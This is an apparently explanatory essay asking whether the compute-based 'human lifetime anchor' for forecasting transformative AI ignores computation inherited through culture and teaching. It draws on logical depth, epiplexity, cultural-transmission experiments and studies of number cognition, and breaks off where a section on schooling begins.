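# Culture, teaching and the human lifetime anchor: does one brain's computation undercount the cost of human competence?

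## The lifetime anchor and the objection from culture

The human lifetime anchor is a hypothesis about how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to transform the world economy. The computation a brain performs from birth to adulthood turns an infant into a capable adult, so perhaps a machine could reach comparable ability with a comparable amount. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put that amount at about 10^24 arithmetic operations before adjustment and treated it as one of six possible guides to when TAI might arrive.

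The objection from culture is based on how much adults learn from other people. Adults speak languages they did not invent and calculate with numerals that took other people centuries to work out. Most of what an engineer or a nurse knows came from teachers, colleagues and books. If other brains did much of the computation behind one person's competence, counting only that person's brain may leave out most of it.

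### What the forecast measures

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Cotra worked, uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra has in mind something like a tenfold jump in economic growth, from about 3% a year to about 30%. According to a summary of the report by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra's forecast addresses the narrower question of when a developer could afford the computation to train a single model whose many copies, once running, would change the world that much.

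Training takes the most computation. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's lay account of the report, describes it as trial and error on a huge scale. A neural network starts in a random state. It receives a photograph, guesses whether the animal is a cat or a dog, is given the right answer, and adjusts its internal connections to do slightly better on similar photographs. After perhaps a million rounds, it sorts cats from dogs reliably. Every round takes arithmetic, and a bigger network needs more of it.

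The unit for that arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures a rate, like litres and litres per second for water. Because the amounts are enormous, forecasters compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^27 is three orders of magnitude (a thousand times) larger than 10^24. GPT-3, the most advanced AI model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. That article, a later review of the report, finds the report's central forecast of the 2050s no longer plausible.

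Nobody had trained a transformative model by 2020, so Cotra could not look up how much computation it takes. Cotra instead took the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. Epoch AI points out that the answer depends on how long one thinks the training lasted (one childhood, or the whole of animal evolution) and on how much computation went on at each moment.

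### One brain, thirty-two years

The lifetime anchor takes the childhood reading. Cotra supposes that an intelligent person needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity, and that a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

The first factor, the brain's computation per second, is an estimate with wide margins, while the second is uncontroversial. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Steven Byrnes, 2021) traces the estimate to a report by Joe Carlsmith on the computing power needed to match the brain. The brain's synapses, the junctions between neurons, receive about 10^14 signals a second, and Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each one. Taking 10 FLOP, the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, gives 10^15 FLOP/s. Using either end instead would change the lifetime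 total by a factor of ten.

On Cotra's optimistic assumption of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, 10^24 FLOP would have cost around $10 million in 2020, a very low price for changing the world. DeepMind had already used about a tenth as much computation on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra did not believe 10^24 FLOP would be enough, even if a human lifetime was the right benchmark, and gave four reasons for raising the median estimate by about three orders of magnitude, to 10^27 FLOP.

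AI models need far more data than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 100 lifetimes of 32 years to read. AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000 such lifetimes, and OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 played for 200. None of these systems was close to transformative, and Cotra saw no reason to expect larger ones to need less data.

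The next reason is that larger models need more training data. For her other hypotheses, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would do about ten times as much computation as a brain per second of experience. A model of that size would also have more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and would therefore need more examples. The factor of ten thus applies both to the computation per second of experience and to the number of seconds, and the total computation rises roughly a hundredfold.

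Cotra also drew on a comparison by Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, between human technologies and their counterparts in nature. Human technologies tend to do 10 to 1,000 times worse on the energy they use when running, and 1,000 to 100,000 times worse on the energy needed to make them. Cotra thought a brain's FLOP/s seemed more like running energy and its lifetime computation more like manufacturing energy, so the larger gap seemed to be the relevant one.

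The remaining reason is that evolution may have given babies built-in expectations about faces, the structure of language, and objects having edges and falling when dropped. Either researchers would have to find out by trial and error how to build these into a model, or the model would have to do some extra learning at the start.

Culture and teaching are not among Cotra's four reasons. Three concern the inefficiency of machines and would hold even if people learned nothing from one another. Only the fourth, about babies, involves something a human learner receives from outside, namely expectations supplied by the genome. Cotra counts what it would take to give a model the same expectations, but not the computation natural selection used to produce them.

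The factor of 1,000 also cannot be broken down to check whether it allows for culture, because Cotra did not get it by multiplying together a factor for each of the four reasons. She admits that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. It reflects her judgement that a thousand human lifetimes of computation would have an even chance of being enough, with a long tail of larger amounts in case they were not. Companies could already afford training runs at the low end of this range, and no transformative model had appeared, so she then ruled out everything below 10^23 FLOP and gave less probability to amounts between 10^23 and 10^27. That raised the median to about 10^28. She gave the whole hypothesis a weight of only 5%.

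Byrnes thinks the upward shift would be a mistake if future AI used a learning algorithm like the brain's instead of today's neural networks. The amount of text GPT-3 needed would then be irrelevant, because a brain-like algorithm should learn from about as little data as a brain does. Byrnes also rejects the comparison with manufacturing. Carlsmith's figure already converts the activity of neurons and synapses into computer chip operations, so a further allowance for the inefficiency of human engineering would count the same inefficiency twice. Byrnes would even set the multiplier below one. For example, simulating a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm takes a good deal of arithmetic, but a programmer who understands what the ring does can replace it with a one-line formula for a sine wave. Cotra's report rejects Byrnes's assumption about the algorithm, so the two are largely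 discussing different machines. They disagree about the multiplier, but both start from 10^24 FLOP, the computation of a single brain, and the objection from culture challenges that starting figure.

### The other end of the scale

The evolution anchor, another of Cotra's six hypotheses, shows how much the estimate can change when it includes computation beyond a single life. Under this hypothesis, training transformative AI would take as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons appeared about 600 million years (roughly 10^16 seconds) ago. Since tiny animals vastly outnumber large ones, Cotra uses a nematode, a small worm, to represent the average ancestor, and assumes that each ancestor performs 10^4 FLOP/s and that 10^21 are alive at any time. Together they perform 10^25 FLOP per second, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

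This is seventeen orders of magnitude above the unadjusted lifetime anchor. Karnofsky considers it a very conservative basis for a forecast, because machine learning progresses much faster than natural selection, but it is still useful for scale. Epoch AI observes that the lifetime anchor covers 32 years in the life of one of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. The computation behind all those people's thinking falls between 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, and part of what they thought survives as culture.

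### Culture, cumulative culture and teaching

*Beyond social learning* (2021) reports that many researchers define culture as socially learned information. This covers whatever a person picks up from others by watching, listening, asking or reading, such as a recipe or a swear word, but not what comes from genes or solitary trial and error. The field has not settled on how to apply the definition. Nichols (2024), in *Cultural evolution*, reports a worry among members of the Cultural Evolution Society that researchers use "culture", "social learning" and "cumulative culture" in ways that make them hard to pin down in models and experiments. Any attempt to measure what people inherit through culture faces the same problem.

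Cumulative culture is socially learned knowledge and skill that people keep and modify over generations. Each generation drops some of what it inherits, recombines and adds to the rest, and passes on the result. With enough time, this process produces things that no individual could have worked out in one lifetime. Societies without schools rely on it too. Hunter-gatherers, for example, depend on accumulated know-how to find food, make shelters and care for infants.

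Teaching is narrower than social learning. A boy who watches a potter at work learns socially even if the potter ignores him. The potter teaches when she goes to some trouble so that he will learn, by slowing down, correcting his grip or giving him an easier pot to start with. Writing a textbook also counts as teaching, even if the author never meets the reader.

Culture matters to FLOP estimates because of inherited computation, which is work done by other minds whose result a learner receives without redoing it. For example, a ten-year-old who multiplies 47 by 36 on paper relies on place-value numerals, in which the 4 in 47 means forty, and on a procedure that breaks one hard multiplication into four easy ones. People took many centuries to develop both. She learned them in a few months of lessons, and the lifetime anchor counts her brain's computation during those months but not the earlier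 work of the people who developed them.

### The undercount argument

Put in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. An adult's competence depends on knowledge that the person could not have produced alone.
2. Producing that knowledge took computation in other people's brains.
3. The lifetime anchor counts the computation of one brain.
4. The anchor therefore understates the computational cost of human competence.
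5. Anyone who builds an AI of comparable competence must pay the full cost.
6. The anchor is therefore too low to serve as a forecast of what training transformative AI will take.

The first premise is an empirical claim about people, and it is clearly truer of some abilities than others. Children can learn to walk, for example, without inheriting a civilisation's knowledge. The second premise is hard to deny once one accepts Cotra's way of counting, since a brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s in a pupil runs at about the same rate in an inventor. It can hold even though some useful customs were never reasoned out, and spread because the people who happened to follow them did well without understanding why. The computation behind such customs is spread over many lives and is difficult to attribute.

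The third premise is true by construction but easy to overinterpret. The 32 years include every lesson the person sat through and every book she read, so the anchor counts the work of learning. It omits the work of coming up with that knowledge and of teaching it.

Steps 4 and 5 are the contested ones. Step 4 depends on what "the cost of human competence" means. For the girl's multiplication, it could mean all the labour that went into place-value arithmetic since people first kept tallies on bone. It could also mean her share of that labour if it is divided among everyone who has ever used the result, or only the extra effort of teaching it to one more child. These amounts differ enormously, and nothing in the premises before step 4 determines which one to count.

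Step 5 moves from people to engineering, and someone can accept everything up to step 4 and still reject it. An AI that had to rediscover arithmetic, chemistry and law would need extra computation to do so, but one that can read the books may not. Byrnes remarks, in a discussion under the post, that AIs in training already have human textbooks and lectures to learn from. A defender of step 5 can reply that books hold only part of what a teacher in the room gets across, and that a machine might have to use additional computation to make up the rest. Karnofsky's examples of what a transformative AI would have to do begin with learning science from teachers, textbooks and homework as effectively as a human can, which presupposes that the textbooks already exist.

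## How knowledge can carry computation done by other people

The second premise of the undercount argument is that other people's brains did computation to produce the knowledge a person inherits. This describes some inherited knowledge better than the rest. Suppose a young sailor learns from a group of older sailors. They give her a chart of the rocks, which somebody made by going out and finding them. They teach her a method of plotting a course around the rocks, which somebody worked out from geometry. They may also teach her a way of stowing cargo that has survived because ships loaded that way sank less often, though no captain knew why. Of the three, only the plotting method is plainly the product of thought.

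The chart carries data, which are observations that other people made. The plotting method carries computation, meaning results that people worked out from what they already knew. The stowage custom carries selection, meaning that it outlasted its rivals because its users did better. The test for telling data from computation is whether the sailor could work something out alone in a room with her existing knowledge, plenty of paper and unlimited time. She could in principle work out the plotting method, but never the position of the rocks. She probably couldn't work out the stowage custom either, since the trials that favoured it took place at sea and nobody recorded them. Most real knowledge is a mixture. Even the chart contains some computation, because surveyors used trigonometry to turn their sightings into positions.

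### Finding an answer and checking it

Inherited computation saves effort because finding an answer often takes far more work than checking or using it. For example, 8,633 is the product of two prime numbers. A pupil who knows no clever method can find them by dividing by 2, then by each odd number from 3 up, until a division leaves no remainder. She succeeds at 89, on her 45th division, and the other factor is 97. A classmate who is told "89 and 97" can check the answer with one long multiplication, which takes four single-digit products and some adding.

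The gap widens quickly as the numbers grow. With two six-digit primes, the search can take half a million divisions, while the check takes 36 single-digit products. With two 20-digit primes, the search can take about 5 × 10^19 divisions, while the check takes 400 products. Better methods than trial division narrow the gap but don't close it.

The classmate was spared the search but learned nothing new about the world, since the number 8,633 already determines its factors. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example: AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself. It saw no human games, and both the rules of chess and the program's learning procedure are short to write down. Yet the trained network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Under the two standard theories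 of information, which ignore how long a calculation takes, processing cannot add information to what went in, so AlphaZero would have learned next to nothing.

Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, treat what a learner gains from past data as time saved. They consider a solver that can find the answer to any task whose answers it can check, given long enough, and prove that

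log (maximum speed-up) = I(h : D)

Here h is the solution, D is the data the solver learned from, and I(h : D) is the number of bits of information they share. With logarithms to base 2, each shared bit doubles the possible speed-up. The factor 89 takes seven binary digits to write, so a hint containing all of it could make a blind search up to 2^7, or 128, times faster. A search through all seven-digit binary numbers would have to try about that many candidates.

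### Logical depth

In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, introduced logical depth, a measure of the computation behind an object. An object's logical depth is roughly how long the shortest computer program that produces it takes to run. Bennett uses the shortest program because he treats it as the most plausible explanation of the object, since it assumes the least.

The exact definition also covers programs a few bits longer than the shortest one, since they might finish much sooner. Bennett (2012), in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps could be made at least s bits shorter, so any quick explanation of the object contains at least s bits of arbitrary assumptions.

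A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A million coin tosses are also shallow, because no program for them is much shorter than the list of results, and a program that contains the list can just print it. The second million digits of pi may be deep, because the short program for them has to calculate the first million along the way, but nobody has proved that they are. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, gives a fossil as a physical example of depth, because it is plausible only as the result of a long evolution.

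For a learner, the important quantity is depth relative to what she already has. Suppose she has the product of two 1,000-digit primes and wants the factors. A very short program can find them by trial division, but it will run for longer than anyone can wait. Unless someone discovers a fast way to factor, a program that finishes quickly has to contain a long hint about the answer. The hint could be the first half of one factor, which takes about 1,660 bits to write down, because known methods can quickly work out the rest. The factors are therefore deep relative to their product. The measure is not informative for a pair as short as 89 and 97, which takes only 14 bits to write down. Bennett considers depth reasonably robust only for objects longer than a few thousand bits.

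Bennett proved that depth obeys a slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that involves chance can do so only with low probability. In outline, if a short, fast procedure could turn a shallow object into a deep one, running it after the shallow object's own short, fast program would produce the deep object quickly, so that object would not be deep.

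Something deep can be copied quickly, however. A flask of sterile broth will not turn into a bacterial culture by itself in an afternoon, but it soon will if someone adds a single bacterium. The bacterium already contains nearly all the depth of the culture that grows from it.

This is why a deep object saves its receiver time. If a result is deep relative to what a learner knows, she can reach it quickly only if a teacher, a book or some other outside source supplies the missing bits. Reading takes time in proportion to the length of the text, however long the contents took to work out.

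Bennett's law is approximate, because different computers need different numbers of steps for the same task. Depth is also uncomputable, meaning no general procedure can calculate it for every object. *Feasible Depth* (Doty and Moser, 2007) defines two more restricted versions of depth, one for machines with a fixed amount of memory and one for programs whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The paper proves a slow growth law for both, so the law does not depend on unlimited computation.

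### What a limited learner can extract

Depth measures time. Finzi and colleagues measure bits: their "epiplexity" is the amount of structure that a learner with a limited budget of computation can extract from data. Imagine compressing the data as far as possible, using a program that must finish within a time T. The result has two parts: the program, which captures the patterns, and a list of corrections for whatever the program fails to predict. The best program P is the one that minimises

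|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average length of the corrections for data X. Epiplexity is the length of the best program. The length of the corrections is the time-bounded entropy, which is everything that looks random to this learner. A well-encrypted message is almost all entropy to someone without the key, even if the original is a love letter.

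In the abstract, Finzi and colleagues say they will show that computation can create information, but most of their theorems concern the random part. One theorem deals with pseudorandom generators, which are short programs that stretch a small random seed into a long string that no reasonably fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. They prove that the output has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, which means the computation has created something unpredictable that contains almost nothing to learn.

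Only one theorem shows that high epiplexity exists. It assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and proves that for some data sources, epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. Finzi and colleagues call this a very modest amount, and the proof does not produce an example.

Experiments by Finzi and colleagues suggest that computation can create learnable structure. They used a row of 64 cells, each on or off, with a fixed rule that sets a cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They applied the rule 48 times to random starting rows and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With one rule, the models soon predicted perfectly, so there was little to learn. With another, they made no progress. With a third, known as rule 54, they improved slowly for as long as training continued,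 and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are about equally short and took the same amount of computation to run, so the amount of computation behind a result is a poor guide to how much anyone can learn from it.

In another experiment with rule 54, models with enough computation did best by working through the rule step by step. Models with less computation had to predict the last row directly, which probably meant learning which shapes travel along the row and what happens when they collide. This approach takes a longer program but fewer steps. Much human know-how similarly replaces calculation with memory, as when a carpenter remembers which joints hold and so does not have to calculate the forces in each one.

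Epiplexity does not show where structure came from. A table of tides, which rests on observation, might have the same epiplexity as a book of theorems, which rests on reasoning. Epiplexity also cannot be converted into inherited FLOP, because it measures how much structure a learner extracts, not how much work she avoids.

### Five cases

A friend's telephone number is data, since no amount of reasoning would produce it. But like the factors of 8,633, it is hard to find and easy to check. A caller might have to try ten million seven-digit numbers, and a single call would confirm the right one. So a gap between finding and checking is not enough to show that someone has inherited computation. Achille and Soatto's formula does not separate the two cases either, because it measures how much a hint speeds up the search, wherever the hint came from.

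The rule of driving on the left is also data, but only one bit, however much history lies behind it. A newcomer can easily work out that everybody should keep to the same side, but not which side the country chose. Bennett uses the term "frozen accidents" for genome features that could just as well have turned out otherwise, and the choice of side is a frozen accident of culture.

A table of logarithms is almost pure computation. To multiply 47 by 36, its user looks up 1.6721 and 1.5563, adds them to get 3.2284, and finds that this is the logarithm of 1,692. Anyone who knows what a logarithm is could produce the table without observing the world. But the table is not deep, because a computer that uses 100 operations for each of 10,000 entries finishes in a million steps, which take a fraction of a second. A person who takes ten seconds over each operation needs nearly 2,800 hours. So inherited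 computation can consist of a large amount of easy work as well as difficult discoveries.

Calculus carries computation of a more useful kind. A student without it can estimate the area under the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 by cutting the area into 1,000 thin strips, squaring a number for each and adding up the results. Using the taller side of each strip as its height gives about 0.3338. A student who knows the rule for integrating x² gets exactly one third in a single line, and related rules work for many other curves. Bennett calls an object "wise" if it is deep and makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects shallow relative to it, and calculus fits that description at least informally. Deep objects aren't always useful. Bennett once found the pull-tab of a beer can outside a hotel and judged that it probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilisation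 that produced the beer, since hardly anything else could account for it, but nobody could learn much from the tab.

Manioc processing is the hardest case for one person to work out alone. Bitter manioc, or cassava, is a root crop that releases cyanide when crushed or chewed. In the Amazon, cooks grate the roots, rinse and squeeze the pulp, leave it to stand and then cook it, a process that can take several days. Boiling alone removes much of the bitterness, so a cook who did only that might taste nothing wrong. Small doses of cyanide can take years to cause visible harm, so she would have little chance of tracing an illness to the steps she had skipped.

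The procedure seems to carry mainly selection. Households that followed it stayed healthier, and others copied them. It probably also carries some data, since people must have noticed the taste and the worst poisonings, and it carries some computation if anyone reasoned that rinsing would wash the bitterness away. Nobody knows the proportions. This makes manioc an awkward case for the second premise, because the discovery took a great deal of illness and generations of ordinary cooking, which were largely not reasoning about the problem. One could still count the brain activity of everyone who lived through those trials, much as Cotra's evolution anchor counts the brains of animals that natural selection shaped. The total would be large, but it would be a poor guide to how hard the problem was to think through.

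### Why people need one another's results

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) explains cumulative culture as a response to three limits. People have limited time, so they must do all their learning in far less than a million hours and recognise a tiger after very few examples. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain of fixed capacity. They also have limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain directly into another.

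The third limit makes the other two harder to escape. Griffiths observes that if minds could exchange memories directly, others could benefit from the experience of a tiger's victim. People instead get some of this benefit through language, teaching, writing and the division of labour. Griffiths also distinguishes two reasons for pooling effort. Inference, or finding out what is true, requires more data than one person can gather, as in science, and optimisation, or finding better solutions, requires more computation than one brain can supply, as in technology.

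Limited communication also affects which results are worth passing on. Computers have shown that any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but the shortest solutions have so little pattern that storing them takes a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers use methods that take about 50 moves but fit into a short booklet, so a person can learn them.

Griffiths's account suggests that selection can be a kind of computation too. A particle filter is a statistical algorithm that keeps a collection of guesses, weights each by how well it fits new data, and draws a new collection in which the better guesses appear more often. In the cultural version, each person holds one belief, and each new generation prefers to learn from people whose beliefs have worked. The population's beliefs come to roughly match those given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating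 on evidence, although no individual does the calculation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the households in a village rinse their manioc, and that 90% of them stay healthy, compared with 60% of the others. If every young cook copies a healthy household at random, the share that rinses rises from 50% to 60% after one generation, 69% after two, and about 98% after ten. The village solves a problem even though each cook only chooses whom to copy.

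Gabora (2013), in *Cultural Evolution as Distributed Computation*, rejects selection as the main mechanism of cultural evolution. Gabora argues that people rework ideas in their heads before passing them on, and that they think strategically to produce a few candidates, whereas natural selection would produce many at random. In Gabora's computer model, simulated agents invent actions and imitate their neighbours. The average quality of their actions kept rising when they could chain simple actions into complex ones, but without chaining they settled on a fixed set. Gabora chose the rules for which actions counted as good, so the model shows that such a process can accumulate improvements. It doesn't show how much of real culture arose that way. If Gabora is right, more of what people inherit comes from thought, and the second premise covers more of it.

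### Brain activity and useful work

One might object that "computation" is only a metaphor here. An estimate of the brain's FLOP measures how much computing it would take to reproduce the activity of its neurons, whatever that activity achieves. If the pupil spends ten seconds on each of her 45 divisions, her brain performs about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP at Cotra's rate, while a pocket calculator needs only the 45 divisions. The rest of her brain's activity goes into seeing the page, holding the pencil, thinking about other things, and doing arithmetic in the roundabout way that neurons do it.

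Bennett's theory supports the objection. Old rocks contain evidence of their great age, such as their isotope proportions, but they are not deep if a computer can quickly recreate their long, uneventful history. A century of brain activity might likewise produce something that a better method would have reached in an hour, so we can't infer an idea's depth from the FLOP used to produce it.

The FLOP figure can still serve as an upper bound on the depth that thinkers add. If a computer can simulate a process in t steps, the slow growth law makes it unlikely that the process produced anything much deeper than t. If Cotra's rate is enough to simulate a brain, thinkers whose brains performed 10^22 FLOP between them are unlikely to have added much more than 10^22 steps of depth to what they started with. A lower bound is much harder to find, because it requires showing that no equally simple process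 could have reached the result sooner.

Gabora raises a different difficulty, that some creative thought may not be algorithmic. For instance, no procedure can list every possible use of an old tyre, yet somebody thought of making one into a swing. Logical depth would not apply to such thought, but brain FLOP would, because it counts all neural activity.

The lifetime anchor counts all brain activity over a billion seconds, including sleep, daydreams and wrong answers at school. An estimate that adds the brain activity of earlier generations uses the same measure, so anyone who dismisses it as a metaphor should have the same doubts about the anchor. But the activity behind a discovery differs from the work a learner avoids. If ten people make the same discovery independently, they use roughly ten times as much computation as one would, but a pupil who learns it from any of them avoids only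 the work of making it once. How much work she avoids depends on how far she would have got alone, which researchers can test by giving some people a solution and leaving others to look for it.

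## Evidence that people inherit solutions they would not find alone

The undercount argument assumes that an adult's competence depends on knowledge the person could not have produced alone. Researchers can't test this for a person's competence as a whole, because they would have to raise a child without language or company. But they can give adults an unfamiliar problem and control what those adults see of other people's attempts. They can also study adults who grew up without one specific piece of culture.

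### A sorting puzzle over twelve generations

In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues recruited 3,450 people online and asked each to put a row of six images into a hidden order. Participants could learn about the order only by picking two images, which swapped places if they were the wrong way round. They earned more if they used fewer comparisons.

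The 150 people in the first generation worked alone. In later generations, each newcomer saw a sample of eight people from the previous generation, chose up to three, and learned from their demonstrations and written descriptions. Newcomers could see each candidate's score in ten populations but not in ten others, where they had no way to pick out the best.

Two methods became common. Selection sort compares the image in first place with each of the others, which leaves the right image there, then does the same for second place and so on. It always takes 15 comparisons. Gnome sort compares neighbours. When two neighbours swap, the user keeps comparing the image that moved back with the one before it until a pair doesn't swap, then returns to where the first swap happened and continues. This takes only five comparisons if the row is already in order, and about 11 on average over all 720 possible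 orders.

Of the 150 people who worked alone, only 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort. More than half used no method the experimenters could identify. Selection sort came to dominate nine out of ten populations where newcomers could not see scores, because a fixed list of comparisons is easy to pick up. Gnome sort came to dominate eight out of ten populations where newcomers could see scores, and more than half of the participants in the last two generations used it. On a scale with a theoretical maximum of 1, people working alone averaged 0.33. In the last four generations, those who copied without seeing scores averaged 0.43, and those who could see them averaged 0.51.

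A person with enough time could work out gnome sort, just as they could work out the sailor's method of plotting a course. About one in eight participants working alone did so within a single online session. The experiment therefore shows that most people didn't find the solution alone, not that they couldn't have. It also shows that a population can keep a method that only a few of its members discover.

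More practice did not close the gap. In a follow-up experiment, people working alone got 52 trials, as many as four generations have between them. They still did worse than people who could choose whom to copy by score, but better than people who copied blindly, so inheriting solutions was better than working alone only when learners could tell good solutions from bad ones. Of the people who learned from a high scorer, 65% did not become high scorers themselves.

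### A wheel that improves along a chain

Manioc cooks, unlike people who learn gnome sort, often cannot explain why their procedure works. Some researchers think much of technology developed the same way, through small improvements that nobody fully understood. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) compares three versions of an experiment testing this idea.

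Maxime Derex's group ran the original experiment in Lille with 140 students. A wheel rolls down a sloping track one metre long. It has four spokes, each with a weight that can sit in any of 12 positions, which allows 20,736 arrangements. Two properties determine how fast the wheel goes. Placing the weights close to the hub makes it easier to spin. Setting them off balance in the right direction raises its centre of mass at the start, so it sets off faster.

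The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts and passed the last two arrangements, with their speeds, to the next student. Each student then predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. Across 14 chains, the average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154. Scores on the prediction test hardly changed, averaging 4.6 out of ten for the first student and 4.5 for the fifth.

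In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but their wheels improved no faster. Only six of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both properties, and 18 got one that was irrelevant. Students who inherited a theory about spinning mostly built compact, balanced wheels, and ended up knowing more about spinning and less about the centre of mass. *Social information can potentiate understanding despite inhibiting cognitive effort* (Derex and Boyd, 2018) similarly found that information from other people could both help and hinder participants trying to work out a general rule.

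François Osiurak's group in Lyon repeated part of the wheel experiment and reached a different conclusion. People who worked on the wheel understood it better afterwards, even when they received nothing from others. Copying a predecessor's wheel could also improve their understanding. The group took this as evidence that people reason about the objects they copy.

Högberg and colleagues ran the third version in Gothenburg, with 90 people in 18 chains. Wheel speeds rose much as they had in Lille. The researchers also graded the written theories, which improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the prediction test were unrelated to theory quality or wheel speed. The researchers conclude that the test was flawed, because participants practised building wheels but were tested on comparing wheels designed by someone else.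 The finding that wheels improve along the chains has therefore held up better than the claim that they improve without understanding.

The wheel is weaker evidence for the undercount argument than the sorting puzzle is. A chain of five people gets 25 attempts, while its first member gets only five. Neither the Lille nor the Gothenburg experiment tested a person working alone for 25 attempts, who might have done as well as a chain. In a basket-making experiment, people working alone did improve their baskets over repeated attempts, and *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* attributes this partly to reasoning about cause and effect.

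### Adults without number words

The Gothenburg sessions lasted 20 to 35 minutes, and someone who fails to invent a method in that time might manage it in a year. Adults who grew up without a common cultural tool have had much longer to invent it. Exact counting is the best-studied example of such a tool.

The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers in the Brazilian Amazon. Frank, Everett and colleagues found that their language has no word for any exact number, even one (*Number as a cognitive technology*, 2008). When the experimenters added spools of thread one at a time, speakers used *hói* only for a single spool. When the experimenters started with ten and took them away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six, so it seems to mean something like "few".

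Before these naming sessions, Frank and colleagues had asked 14 adults, most of the adult population of one village, to put out as many balloons as there were spools. They varied how the participants saw the spools:

| How the experimenter presented the spools | Correct trials |
|---|---|
| In a line, with room for a matching line of balloons | 54 of 56 |
| In a line, but in uneven clusters | 50 of 56 |
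| In a line pointing away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| In a line, then hidden behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Dropped one at a time into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

The Pirahã participants did well when they could pair each balloon with a spool, and badly when they had to remember the number or reproduce it elsewhere on the table. Their answers in the harder tasks were good estimates, with a spread of roughly 15 to 20% of the number of spools, so with ten spools they would typically be off by one or two. English speakers make the same kind of estimate when another verbal task keeps them from counting in words. The Pirahã appear to have the same mental abilities as English speakers but to lack words for counting.

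Frank and colleagues conclude that number words help people remember and compare exact quantities but do not create the idea of an exact quantity. Researchers dispute the results of the easy tasks. Peter Gordon, who tested the Pirahã earlier, found errors even when participants could match objects one to one, though the batteries he used may have rolled on an uneven surface. In a later retest, Pirahã speakers again failed to match more than three objects consistently, even with everything in view. Both sides agree that the Pirahã have difficulty when they must remember a number.

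The Pirahã differ from numerate societies in many ways besides vocabulary, and perhaps they have little use for exact numbers. Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues addressed this possibility in *Number without a language model* (2011) by testing four deaf adults in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29. The four could not hear Spanish and had never had access to a sign language, so they communicated in their own gestures, called homesign. But they had paid jobs and lived among people who counted. They could tell that a 20-unit note was worth more than a 10-unit note, and most could compare a pile of coins with a note.

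The homesigners used their fingers to tell others about quantities. When a card showed one, two or three objects, they always held up the right number. When it showed more than three, they were right on only 44% of trials, even with as much time as they wanted. In one story about ten sheep, a homesigner held up nine fingers. When they had to match one set of objects with another, they were right 33% of the time for sets larger than three. Four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school scored 91% on the same sets, and two deaf users of American Sign Language scored 94%, so neither deafness nor lack of schooling can explain the difference.

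The homesigners understood that a set has an exact size. In another task, the experimenter put objects in a box, showed their number on her fingers, and then stirred them, added some or took one away. The homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time when the number had not changed, and never when it had. But they lacked a reliable way to find the new number. They sometimes matched their fingers to objects they could see, but never did this when objects came one after another, where it would have helped most.

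Four people are a small sample, but the result supports the undercount argument's premise better than the laboratory puzzles do. These adults had lived for more than 20 years among people who counted, and they had money to handle and fingers to count on, yet none of them had worked out a general counting routine. The inheritance they lacked consists only of a list of words or signs in a fixed order and the rule of giving one to each object.

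A lack of number words doesn't always leave people without an exact method. *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition* describes a comparison of children in Melbourne with Indigenous children in northern Australia whose languages have no words for large exact numbers. The two groups did equally well on exact number tasks, but the Indigenous children relied on spatial strategies that the Melbourne children rarely used. They may have learned these strategies from others, too. Among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, however, adults could match quantities exactly only up to about the number they could count to aloud.

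Speakers of Awetý, another Amazonian language, took similar tests in a study published in 2026. According to an earlier description, the language had at most ten number words, but it turned out to have 20. Twelve Awetý speakers did about as well as 12 speakers of Brazilian Portuguese on tasks that required no spoken answer. This is consistent with the idea that people can handle exact numbers up to the limit of their number words. The mistaken earlier count also shows that published accounts of small languages may understate what their speakers can do.

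### An extra year of school

Schooling passes on many skills besides counting, and people differ in how much schooling they get. But pupils who do well on intelligence tests also tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling cannot isolate its effect.

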